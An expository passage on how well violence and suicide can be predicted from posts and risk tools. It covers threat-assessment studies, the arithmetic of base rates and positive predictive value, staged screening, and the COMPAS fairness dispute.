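The convicted users wrote about weapons roughly 13 times as often as the others, but called for violence about as often. This fits the Stormfront results fairly well, since in both cases telling other people to attack was a poor sign that someone would attack. Talk of practical preparation, such as one convicted user's statement that "our ammo has arrived", may be a better sign than a long post about race war.

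Threats were less useful. The percentages work out at about 37 threatening posts by the convicted users and 23 by the others, so the unconvicted half of the sample made more than a third of the threats. That share would be far higher in the general population, where nearly everyone is unconvicted. The comparison also involves only 20 people, so one man who often posts about his guns could account for much of the difference in weapons posts.

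Brown and colleagues then used all 74 users to train and test a random forest that predicted whether a set of ten posts came from someone who was later convicted. They tested it on users left out of its training. The best version had an AUC of 0.71 and classified 77% of the sets correctly, but labelling every set "not convicted" would have been correct 73% of the time. Versions that used only the topics of the posts had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61, not far above guessing. Adding the length of the posts, the punctuation and the number of links produced most of the improvement.

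Brown and colleagues interpret heavy punctuation as a sign of strong feeling, but the program may partly have learned to tell forum posts from chat messages. Convicted users had written 91% of the collected posts from Iron March, a forum, but only 10% of those from Discord, a chat service where people tend to write short messages with little punctuation.

The offences also varied widely. Only three of the 26 people had been convicted of murder and seven of assault. Others had joined a banned organisation or possessed terrorist material. Three had made violent threats and three had distributed harmful content, so their offences were themselves forms of expression. Some of the 48 may also have committed undiscovered crimes, or may commit crimes later. Brown and colleagues say the program should only be used alongside other evidence to help investigators decide what to read first, and should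 not be used to identify dangerous people. With an AUC of 0.71, the program would need testing even for this limited use.

### What threat assessors look for

Professional threat assessors know that most people who make threats don't carry them out. The Department of Justice's *School Threats Prevention Resource Guide* distinguishes between making a threat and posing one. A boy who shouts that he will blow up the school has made a threat, but he may not know how to build a bomb. A boy who is buying the parts for one poses a threat even if he has said nothing to anyone.

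Assessors therefore try to find out whether a person has a target, a plan and the means to carry it out, and whether his behaviour has recently changed. Meloy and O'Toole list leakage as one of eight "warning behaviours" and say that judging a single remark on its own will probably lead to a wrong assessment. Different people may see different parts of the case, as when a classmate hears the remark but only the family knows there is a new rifle in the house.

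The best direct support for this approach is a small German study, *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2014). It compares nine people who attacked schools between 1999 and 2010 with 31 students who had worried the authorities but turned out to have no serious intention of attacking.

| Warning behaviour | School attackers | Other students |
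|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 9 of 9 | 28 of 31 |
| Direct threat to the target or police | 1 of 9 | 12 of 31 |
| Research, planning or preparation | 9 of 9 | 2 of 31 |
| Growing fixation on a person or cause | 8 of 8 | 5 of 31 |
| Identification with earlier attackers, soldiers or a cause | 9 of 9 | 3 of 31 |
| First act of unrelated violence | 5 of 9 | 1 of 31 |
| Burst of activity related to the target | 2 of 9 | 0 of 31 |
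| Desperation, with violence seeming the only way out | 7 of 9 | 0 of 31 |

Preparation separated the two groups almost perfectly, but leakage was almost useless for telling them apart, mainly because it was how most of the other students had come to the authorities' attention. Leakage would also be of little use for telling apart people whom software flags for making threats, since all of them would have written something alarming.

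But the way the researchers chose the students exaggerates the difference. They excluded anyone whom police or psychiatrists had considered even mildly dangerous, and any case where somebody had stepped in to prevent an attack, for example by confiscating weapons. A student who had bought a gun would probably have been excluded, so the comparison group was almost bound to contain few students who had prepared for an attack. The study shows that leakage alone is weak evidence, but it can't show how many students who make some preparations will go on to attack.

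Larger reviews have the same hindsight problem. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, examined 20 studies of six tools, published up to the end of 2021. Five of the six are checklists that guide an assessor's judgement instead of producing a score by formula. One tool, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), includes the eight warning behaviours. Its assessments had a correlation of 0.62 with outcomes, which is high for this kind of tool, but the results varied widely between studies, all of which used outcomes that were already known. None of the 20 studies in the review followed people after assessing them to see what they did.

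Assessors also agreed with each other less in one of the two studies of ordinary casework (kappa from 0.47 to 0.80) than in research (0.76 to 0.93). Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that these tools are useful checklists for deciding what help or supervision a person needs, but that nobody should base an important security decision on them alone.

Threat assessors say their work is closer to managing cases than to forecasting attacks. The chapter on assessment in the Department of Justice guide is titled "Analysis for Guiding Management". A team that is worried about a student might arrange treatment, talk to his parents about the guns at home, warn the person he has threatened, and check on him again next month. It can do most of this without deciding how likely he is to attack, and some of it would help him even if he was never going to attack anyone. So the lack of good forecasts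 is less damaging to threat assessment than to a system that uses a score to decide whom to report. However, the studies in the review tested the tools, not whether managing a case prevents violence.

It is hard for a team to decide which cases to take on. A team that waited for a specific threat would have missed most of the mass shooters who leaked, because 44 of the 79 had spoken only of violence in general, but investigating every vague remark would soon take up all its time. Peterson and colleagues want schools to make it easier for students to report what they hear, since young attackers most often confide in other young people. They also warn that punishing students who leak may lead others to keep quiet.

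Even a prompt report and a police visit may not prevent an attack. In 2008, police in Finland interviewed Matti Saari, a 22-year-old student, about YouTube videos he had posted of himself firing a gun at a shooting range. He had once told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, but she thought he was joking. The police let him keep the gun because he had a licence for it and had broken no law. The next day he took it to his school and killed ten people.

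## Base rates and false alarms

Plenty of licensed gun owners post videos of themselves at a shooting range, and almost none of them kill anyone. If the Finnish police had disarmed everyone who posted such a video, they would have taken Saari's gun, which seems the obvious choice in hindsight, but nearly everyone else they disarmed would never have killed anyone.

Murder is so uncommon that even software that makes very few mistakes will be wrong about most of the people it flags.

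### Working out how often an alert is right

Suppose a company scans the posts of one million Americans to find those who will commit a murder in the next year. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which is much better than the results of the suicide and violence models in follow-up studies.

If 5 in every 100,000 people commit a murder in a year, 50 of the million will do so. The classifier flags 45 of them and misses five. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,950 people, or about 10,000. Of the roughly 10,045 people flagged, 45 will commit a murder, so the PPV is about 0.45%, or one in 223.

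The same steps give a general formula. The share of the population that the tool flags correctly is the sensitivity times the base rate. The share that it flags wrongly is the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity, times the share of people who will not have the outcome. The PPV is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

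This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of a flag given the outcome into the chance of the outcome given a flag. For murder, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.00005, or 0.000045. Wrong flags add 0.01 × 0.99995, or about 0.01, to the denominator, which is more than 200 times the numerator.

The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, using rounded American rates.

| Outcome | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Cases in a million people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
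|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 5 | 50 | 45 | 10,000 | 0.45% |
| Suicide | 14 | 140 | 126 | 9,999 | 1.2% |
| Arson | 20 | 200 | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| Rape | 36 | 360 | 324 | 9,996 | 3.1% |

Nearly everyone is harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. The PPV rises only because there are more dangerous people to find.

If the company scanned the whole country, about 342 million people, it would wrongly flag about 3.4 million of them as murderers each year. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), American police made about 414,000 arrests for all violent crimes in 2025.

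### What the official rates count

The formula needs the share of people who will have the outcome. For suicide, death certificates give almost exactly this share. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) lists 48,824 deaths in 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000 people. The crime rates are less suitable because they count offences rather than offenders.

For murder this makes little difference, because killers with several victims and victims with several killers roughly cancel out. In 2025, police agencies that send the FBI detailed records reported 15,522 homicide victims and 17,285 known offenders, although these figures include negligent and justifiable killings. The murder rate fell from 5.1 per 100,000 in 2024 to 4.1 in 2025, matching the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. The same tool becomes less reliable as murder becomes rarer, and at a rate of 4.1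 the PPV in the example drops to 0.37%.

The rape rate, 36.1 per 100,000 in 2025, counts rapes that the police know about. The FBI defines rape as penetration without the victim's consent. It replaced an older definition of "forcible" rape in 2013, and the recorded rate rose from 26.9 to 36.5 that year. Some agencies report only the most serious offence in each incident, so they record a rape that ends in murder only as a murder.

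Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, use a victim survey to estimate 2.8 rapes or sexual assaults per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, nearly eight times the police rate for rape. Their figure includes attempts, threats and sexual assaults short of rape. If 280 in every 100,000 people committed such an offence each year, the PPV in the example would be about 20%. The real number of offenders is probably lower, because some have several victims.

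The survey figure is uncertain. In 2024 the government gave half of the households an old questionnaire and half a new one. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports a rate of 2.0 per 1,000 from the old version and 3.2 from the new one. According to the old version, police learned of 46% of these crimes in 2023 and 24% in 2024.

The FBI's *Arson Offenses* (2025) gives a preliminary rate of 20.2 arsons per 100,000 people in 2024, including attempts and covering cars and other belongings as well as buildings. The share of people who commit arson could be well below this rate, because if two teenagers set ten fires, the police may record ten arsons. The figure comes from the agencies that report arson, and the FBI did not estimate a national total in its statistics for 2005.

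### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem can also be written in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see how good a tool would have to be. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

Odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last part, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, is the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone with the outcome than someone without it. In the example, it is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90.

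The odds that a random person will commit a murder this year are 1 to 19,999. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio of 90, which raises them to about 1 to 222. For a flagged person to be as likely as not to commit a murder, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 20,000. If the tool still flagged 90% of future murderers, it could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 other people, instead of one in 100. Among a million people, it would then flag 45 future murderers and 45 others.

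No suicide or violence model described so far comes close. In Spittal and colleagues' review, the pooled sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 95% for suicide give a likelihood ratio of 9. In the small German study of school attackers, the ratio was about 16 for preparing an attack and only 1.1 for leakage.

A very explicit post might be a better predictor. Suppose that one murderer in ten posts a photograph of his gun with the victim's name and a date, and that only one in 200,000 other people posts anything like it. The likelihood ratio is 20,000. In a population of a million that includes 50 murderers, a tool that searched only for such posts would flag five murderers and five other people. Police would probably find that list useful, even though it would miss 45 murderers.

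Confirming such a low false positive rate requires testing many people. If a tool flags nobody in a test on 10,000 harmless people, then by the usual rule of thumb its true false positive rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. For a person flagged by a tool with 90% sensitivity to have an even chance of committing murder, the rate would have to be more than six times lower than that. Showing this would require testing about 67,000 harmless people without flagging any of them. A large platform could run that test in an afternoon, since almost all its users are harmless and it only has to count the flags. Measuring sensitivity is much harder, because the company would need posts that many killers wrote before they killed someone.

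### Psychological tests and preventive detention

Psychologists worked this out in the 1950s. Albert Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of prediction and pointed out that the same limits apply to any rare behaviour. More generally, Paul Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone.

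*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that some psychologists had noticed their colleagues tended to confuse sensitivity with what is now called positive predictive value (PPV). For example, a psychologist who learned that 90% of suicidal patients gave a certain answer might conclude that a patient who gave that answer had a 90% chance of being suicidal.

The murder classifier fails Meehl and Rosen's test. Someone who predicts that nobody will commit murder makes 50 mistakes per million people, while the classifier makes 10,005. A tool passes only if more of its flags are right than wrong, which means a PPV above 50%. For murder, that again requires a likelihood ratio of about 20,000. The test is too strict for some purposes, though, because it counts missing a murderer as no worse than wrongly flagging a harmless person.

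Meehl later applied the argument to civil commitment, in which a court sends someone to a psychiatric hospital without a criminal conviction. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) objected to the belief that experts could identify people "who will kill, rape, or burn". They assumed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and imagined an exceptionally accurate test that would correctly classify 95% of the people who will kill and 95% of those who won't.

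If doctors gave this test to 100,000 people, it would find 95 of the 100 killers, along with 4,995 people who would never kill anyone. Livermore and colleagues thought it obvious that no one could justify locking up all 5,090. Criminal law holds that it is better to let ten guilty men go free than to make one innocent man suffer, and here the authorities would be detaining about 53 harmless people for each killer. (The article has 54, apparently from dividing the total by 95.)

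The example's base rate of one in 1,000 is generous. It is 20 times the yearly murder rate used above, and the article sets no time limit on the prediction. At a base rate of 5 per 100,000, the same test would flag about 1,050 harmless people for every killer.

Livermore and colleagues also argued that experts could not find killers because people's growing insistence on privacy would keep the necessary information out of reach. This objection is much weaker now that people tell chatbots and social media companies so much about themselves, but the base-rate problem has not changed.

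### High AUCs and short deadlines

A developer might reply that his classifier has an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC takes no account of how rare murderers are.

Suppose each of the 50 murderers in the million scores higher than exactly 99% of the other people. The AUC is 0.99, which is close to perfect. But the remaining 1% of the others, about 10,000 people, all score higher than every murderer, so detectives working down from the top of the list would investigate all of them before reaching the first murderer. Real scores would be more spread out, and some murderers would probably come near the top, but you can't tell how many from the AUC.

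A tool with a low AUC can also be useful. The tool that searches only for photographs of guns with names and dates has an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing, because it can't distinguish the 45 murderers it misses from anybody else. But half the people it flags are murderers. For rare crimes, a tool's accuracy about the people it ranks highest matters much more than how well it ranks everyone.

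All the figures so far are for a whole year, but an emergency alert has to cover a much shorter period. If an alert means that someone will commit murder in the next week, the base rate falls to about one in a million. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one alert in 11,600 would be right. For an alert to have an even chance of being right, the likelihood ratio would have to be about a million.

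The likelihood ratio may well be higher for a shorter prediction period, because recent messages are better evidence about the near future. For example, a man's message that he will attack someone tonight is much better evidence about tonight than about next March. But the likelihood ratio has to be 52 times higher for a week than for a year to keep the PPV the same.

A company that scans its users every week has 52 chances a year to wrongly flag each harmless user. With a false positive rate of 1% per scan, it would produce about 520,000 false alerts a year for every million users. If the mistakes fell on different people each time, the software would flag about 41% of harmless users at least once a year. If it kept making the same mistakes about the same people, the share would stay at 1%, but those people would be flagged every week. A specificity of 99% is therefore hard to interpret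 unless the developer says whether it is measured per person, per week or per message.

### Screening in stages

The software could pass the list of 10,045 people to reviewers, who would investigate further and refer only the most worrying cases to the police. Doctors do much the same when they follow a cheap screening test with a more thorough one.

If the reviewers also had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, they would keep about 40 of the 45 murderers and only about 100 of the 10,000 harmless people, which would raise the PPV from 0.45% to 29%. A third stage of the same quality would leave about 36 murderers and one harmless person, even though each test alone would flag far more harmless people than murderers.

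The calculation multiplies the likelihood ratios, 90 × 90 × 90, which is correct only if the errors at each stage are independent of those at the others. In practice, the 10,000 harmless people on the list are the ones who wrote the most alarming things, and a reviewer who reads the same posts is likely to find them alarming too.

The table shows how much this matters for the second stage. In each row, the reviewers keep 90% of the murderers but clear fewer of the harmless people.

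| Harmless people whom reviewers also flag | Murderers left | Harmless people left | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 20% | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 40 | 5,000 | 0.8% |

If the reviewers wrongly confirm half of the harmless cases, the second stage less than doubles the PPV. Using a second language model to check the same message could easily produce a result like the one in the bottom row, especially if both models were trained on similar text and labels.

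A second stage helps most when it uses new facts. A reviewer might find out whether a flagged man owns a gun, ask his sister whether he has been behaving strangely, or discover that the "victim" is a character in his novel. Threat assessment teams do something similar, and it is slow. Reviewers must also look into the private lives of about 10,000 harmless people in every million, which affects those people even if the police never visit them.

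A later stage also cannot identify the people the software missed. Each extra stage misses a few more, and in the example three stages together miss about 14 of the 50 murderers.

### Searching only high-risk groups

Screening only people already at high risk also raises the PPV. If a group's murder rate were 500 per 100,000, which is 100 times the usual rate, the example classifier would have a PPV of about 31%.

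Livermore and colleagues considered a hypothetical case in which people with paranoia were five times as likely to kill as other people. A state that detained everyone with paranoia would lock up 199 harmless people for every killer. If it first gave them a 95% accurate test and detained only those who tested positive, it would still lock up about ten harmless people for every killer.

The method has worked moderately well for violence in psychiatric patients. In the Swedish study, 1.3% of patients committed a violent offence within a year, and the PPV was 11%. The method worked less well for suicide. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) studied 4,800 people admitted consecutively to the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital. The researchers measured most of the warning signs known at the time, and many were related to later suicides and attempts, but all their efforts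 to identify which patients would attempt or die by suicide failed.

A small group also contains only a small share of the cases. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group with 100 times the usual risk, the group contains 1,000 of the million people, and five of them will commit murder. The classifier might find four or five of these, but it will miss the other 45 murderers because it screens only people in the group.

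The classifier may well also work less accurately inside the group than it did outside. Suppose it flags people mainly because they have threatened a partner. In a group of men who have all threatened their partners, the threats don't distinguish the dangerous men from the rest, so the classifier will flag a larger share of the harmless ones. If its specificity fell from 99% to 80%, the PPV in this group would be about 2% instead of 31%. Choosing the group is a first stage of screening, so here too both stages can wrongly flag the same people.

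Livermore and colleagues also had a moral objection. They cited research showing that one could identify groups in which 50% to 80% of people would soon commit some crime or delinquent act. Society left those people free until they committed an offence, yet it detained mentally ill people on much weaker evidence. The objection is strong against detention but weaker against an offer of help, which people can refuse.

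A social media company usually doesn't know who has a criminal record, but it does know whom other users have reported. A woman who reports her former husband's messages has probably identified a man whose risk is much higher than average. Starting with reports would miss dangerous men whom nobody reports, but the company wouldn't have to scan millions of people.

### When the response is mild

A low PPV matters less if the response does little harm. Medical researchers weigh these things with a measure called net benefit:

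Net benefit = correct flags − (wrong flags × w)

Here, w is the harm of an unnecessary response divided by the benefit of a necessary one. If a company would accept up to 20 unnecessary responses for each necessary one, w is 1/20, and the company should respond whenever the chance of the outcome is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The value of w is the odds at which a response is only just worthwhile. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of people, but whole numbers per million are easier to read.

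The suicide classifier makes 126 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones. A helpline message is a minor annoyance to someone who doesn't need it, so the company might accept 1,000 unnecessary messages for each necessary one. A police visit can do far more harm, so the company might accept only 20 unnecessary visits for each necessary one.

| Response | Unnecessary responses accepted for each necessary one | Net benefit of using the classifier | Net benefit of responding to everyone |
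|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 1,000 | 116 | −860 |
| Police visit | 20 | −374 | −49,853 |

Doing nothing has a net benefit of 0, so the classifier is worth using to show helpline messages but not to send the police, although the flags are the same in both cases. People can disagree about the 1,000 and the 20, but the formula makes the disagreement explicit. For police visits, the classifier breaks even at about 79 unnecessary visits for each necessary one.

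A classifier may be unnecessary if the response has almost no downside, such as showing a helpline number. The classifier misses 14 people who will die by suicide. Showing the number to all million users would reach them too, but would add about 71,000 unnecessary messages for each of the 14. Anyone who would accept more than that should show the number to everyone.

The table also undervalues the helpline message, because people who will never kill themselves may still want help. The CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that 14.3 million American adults, or about 5%, seriously thought about suicide in 2024, and 2.2 million attempted it. If the classifier could find people with serious suicidal thoughts as accurately as the example assumes, its PPV would be about 83%. A helpline message may reasonably aim to reach all of these people. Immediate danger, which would justify a police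 visit, has a far lower base rate.

Deciding whether to send police to people flagged by the murder classifier is harder than its PPV of 0.45% might make it seem. Police would make about 222 unnecessary visits for each murderer they reached. Many people would accept that to save a life, and their view would have some merit if every visit were a polite ten-minute conversation that always stopped the murder.

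A police visit does not always prevent an attack. Police spoke to Saari the day before he killed ten people. If visits prevented one murder in ten, there would be about 2,200 unnecessary visits for each life saved, assuming one victim per murderer. The example classifier is also far better than real ones. With the sensitivity and specificity of the suicide models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, the figure would be about 22,000. Officers who believe they are about to meet a murderer will also probably arrive armed and nervous.

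A helpline message would avoid most of this harm but might not protect the intended victim. Warning her could protect her better, but a mistaken warning might frighten her and wreck a marriage. The company would need to know how often each response works and how much harm it does, and a classifier's accuracy figures include neither.

Detention is at the other extreme. If it is better to free ten guilty men than to punish one innocent man, then w is at least 10, and the authorities should detain someone only if the chance that he is dangerous is above about 91%. To reach that threshold for murder within a year, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200,000.

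Some American states can detain sex offenders indefinitely if a court considers them dangerous. The legal scholar Fredrick Vars has asked whether a 1% chance of a future crime could be enough. In an abstract posted by Blackman (2012), Vars describes using decision theory, with assumptions that favour the government, to calculate the lowest chance of reoffending that could justify detention. Of the 20 jurisdictions that detain sex offenders in this way, he found only one with a standard close to that minimum.

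## How accurate criminal justice risk tools are

A risk assessment tool is a checklist or statistical formula for estimating whether someone will offend or reoffend. Experts who advise courts on whether to detain a sex offender usually use one, and police, judges, prisons and parole boards use similar tools for other crimes. These tools have been tested on far more people than any system that scans posts for signs of violence.

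Predicting reoffending is also easier than predicting crime from online activity. The tools assess people whose criminal records are on file, many of whom will offend again. In England and Wales, 27.3% of adults who had recently left prison or received another sentence or a caution committed an offence within a year and were convicted of it (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a Ministry of Justice study). In the general American population, about 0.005% of people commit a murder in a year. If the tools often fail even with detailed records and a high base rate, software with neither will probably do worse, unless people's posts reveal something that their records don't.

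### From items to a risk band

Judges in many American courts see the results of the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The assessment is simple enough to score by hand, and one of its scales estimates the risk that the person will be arrested again before the trial.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
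| Earlier conviction for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a felony | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violence | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

The points add up to between 0 and 13, and a conversion table turns the total into a band from 1 to 6. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one earlier misdemeanour gets six points, which puts him in band 4. The same man arrested at 23 would get four points and be in band 3. The developers chose the items and points by checking which facts in old court cases were associated with new arrests. Each court system decides what a judge should do with a defendant in band 4.

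Other tools use logistic regression, which gives each fact a more exact weight. The program adds up the weights to get a total, s, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). A total of −3 gives a probability of 4.7%. If a further conviction adds 0.7, the total becomes −2.3 and the probability rises to 9.1%. The British probation service uses a formula of this kind, with about 40 variables, to estimate the risk of serious non-sexual violence.

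The names of the bands can mislead. The probation service's score for serious reoffending within two years has traditionally counted as "high" from 6.9% upwards. A man with a score of 7% is therefore in the high band, although about 93 out of 100 people with his score would not commit such an offence in that time. The label makes sense for deciding whom an experienced officer should supervise, but a newspaper reader told that a man was "high risk" would probably assume a much higher chance of serious reoffending.

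### What the reviews found

The best-known review of these tools is *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), by Fazel, Singh and colleagues. It combined 73 samples, totalling nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries. Over an average of about four years, 23.7% of them offended. The reviewers counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. The table gives the median PPV and the median negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged people who did not go on to offend.

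| Offence the tool was meant to predict | PPV | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 41% | 91% |
| Sexual | 23% | 93% |
| Any | 52% | 76% |

More than half of the people flagged for violence did not commit a recorded violent offence, and more than three-quarters of those flagged for a sexual offence did not commit one. The results also varied a lot between samples. For violence, the middle half of the PPVs ranged from 27% to 60%, so a court could not assume its own tool would reach 41%. The reviewers concluded that the tools were fairly good at identifying low-risk people, but that nobody should detain, sentence or release a person based on a score alone.

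The violence tools' PPV of 41% is much higher than the figures for suicide, mostly because the base rates differ. The tools had a median sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of only 36%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If a company used a tool with those figures on a million Americans, it would flag 46 of the 50 future murderers and about 640,000 other people.

Later reviews have been no more favourable. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 11 tools. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Small studies, and those co-written by a tool's developers, tended to report better results. Most studies gave no false positive rate and did not test calibration, so a judge could not tell how far to trust a tool's probabilities.

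Forensic hospitals, which treat offenders with mental illnesses, routinely use risk tools when deciding whom to discharge. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from these hospitals and rated 49 at high risk of bias. Pooled AUCs for violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The evidence on tools for police officers is also weak. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) found that the evidence did not support the routine use of most existing tools, although some newer ones developed on large samples did better.

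Machine learning has not yet changed the accuracy of these tools much. By September 2025, researchers had published at least 40 machine-learning models for predicting violence, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three studies had tested a model on outside data. Even an AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere if its developers measured it on their own data.

### Tools and unaided judgement

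Judges and parole boards must decide whom to release even when they have no tool, so a mediocre tool may still be worth having if their unaided judgement is worse. The evidence for psychologists' long-held belief that formulas predict better than experts was weaker than its reputation. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews, found that two-thirds of the original studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal decisions as a stand-in for judgements of risk, although the law may require a judge to release someone he thinks is dangerous.

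The same research group therefore collected studies that compared tools directly with unaided judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and others, 2025) covers 31 such studies, with 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did. This is good evidence for using a tool when somebody must make a decision about a known offender. It matters less to a company that scans posts, because the company doesn't have to make a decision about each user and can leave nearly all of them alone.

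### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool widely used in American courts, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for general reoffending and another for violence. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Julia Angwin and three colleagues accused the tool of bias against Black people.

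The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Their article opened with two thefts, each of about $80 worth of goods. An 18-year-old Black woman with only minor juvenile offences, who had briefly taken a child's bicycle, scored 8. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, who had shoplifted tools, scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for burgling a warehouse.

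Two cases prove little, but the totals showed a similar pattern. ProPublica treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share labelled lower risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

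ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label from COMPAS, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a lower-risk label. Only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime went on to commit one. That finding received far less attention than the racial disparities.

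Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016). It did not dispute that the error rates differed, but argued that they were the wrong test, because a judge who sees a score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend and needs to know how likely that is. For defendants with the same score, that likelihood was about the same in both groups, as the bottom row of the table shows, and so was the AUC. Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of crime.

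ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that neither side noticed at the time. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the reporters had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had a new arrest, but dropped them if they didn't. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%, which made the PPVs too high. It made little difference to the gap in error rates, because error rates are calculated separately for people with and without a new arrest.

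### Why the error rates differed

Both sides had their sums roughly right. The reason is arithmetic, and it applies to any classifier used on groups with different base rates.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, a tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80%, meaning 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

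| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by allowing 16 wrong flags in group B, which would raise its rate to 20%. Group B would then have 16 correct flags and 16 wrong ones, so its PPV would fall to 50%, while group A's would stay at 80%.

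Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In a group with base rate p, the correct flags make up a share of the group equal to sensitivity × p, and the wrong flags a share equal to the false positive rate × (1 − p). The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

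If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. The formula also reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates. For Black defendants, 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 gives 45%, and for white defendants, 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 gives 23%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). Unless two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no scoring system can meet three conditions at once. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't.

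Which measure of fairness should count depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag gets someone a place on a job scheme, wrong flags do little harm, and it makes sense to care mainly that a given score means the same risk for everybody. If a flag keeps someone in jail, people who are wrongly flagged have a strong complaint. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be flagged than white defendants who did not. A court could equalise these false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but that would mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which American courts would probably not accept.

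The false positive rate is also less reliable as a test of bias because it can fall when the police behave worse. If they began arresting many more low-risk Black people for trivial offences, nearly all of those people would get low scores and stay out of serious trouble. The false positive rate for Black defendants would then fall, and COMPAS would look fairer. Calibration can't establish whether COMPAS is biased either, because all these figures count new arrests, and the police don't catch everybody who commits a crime.

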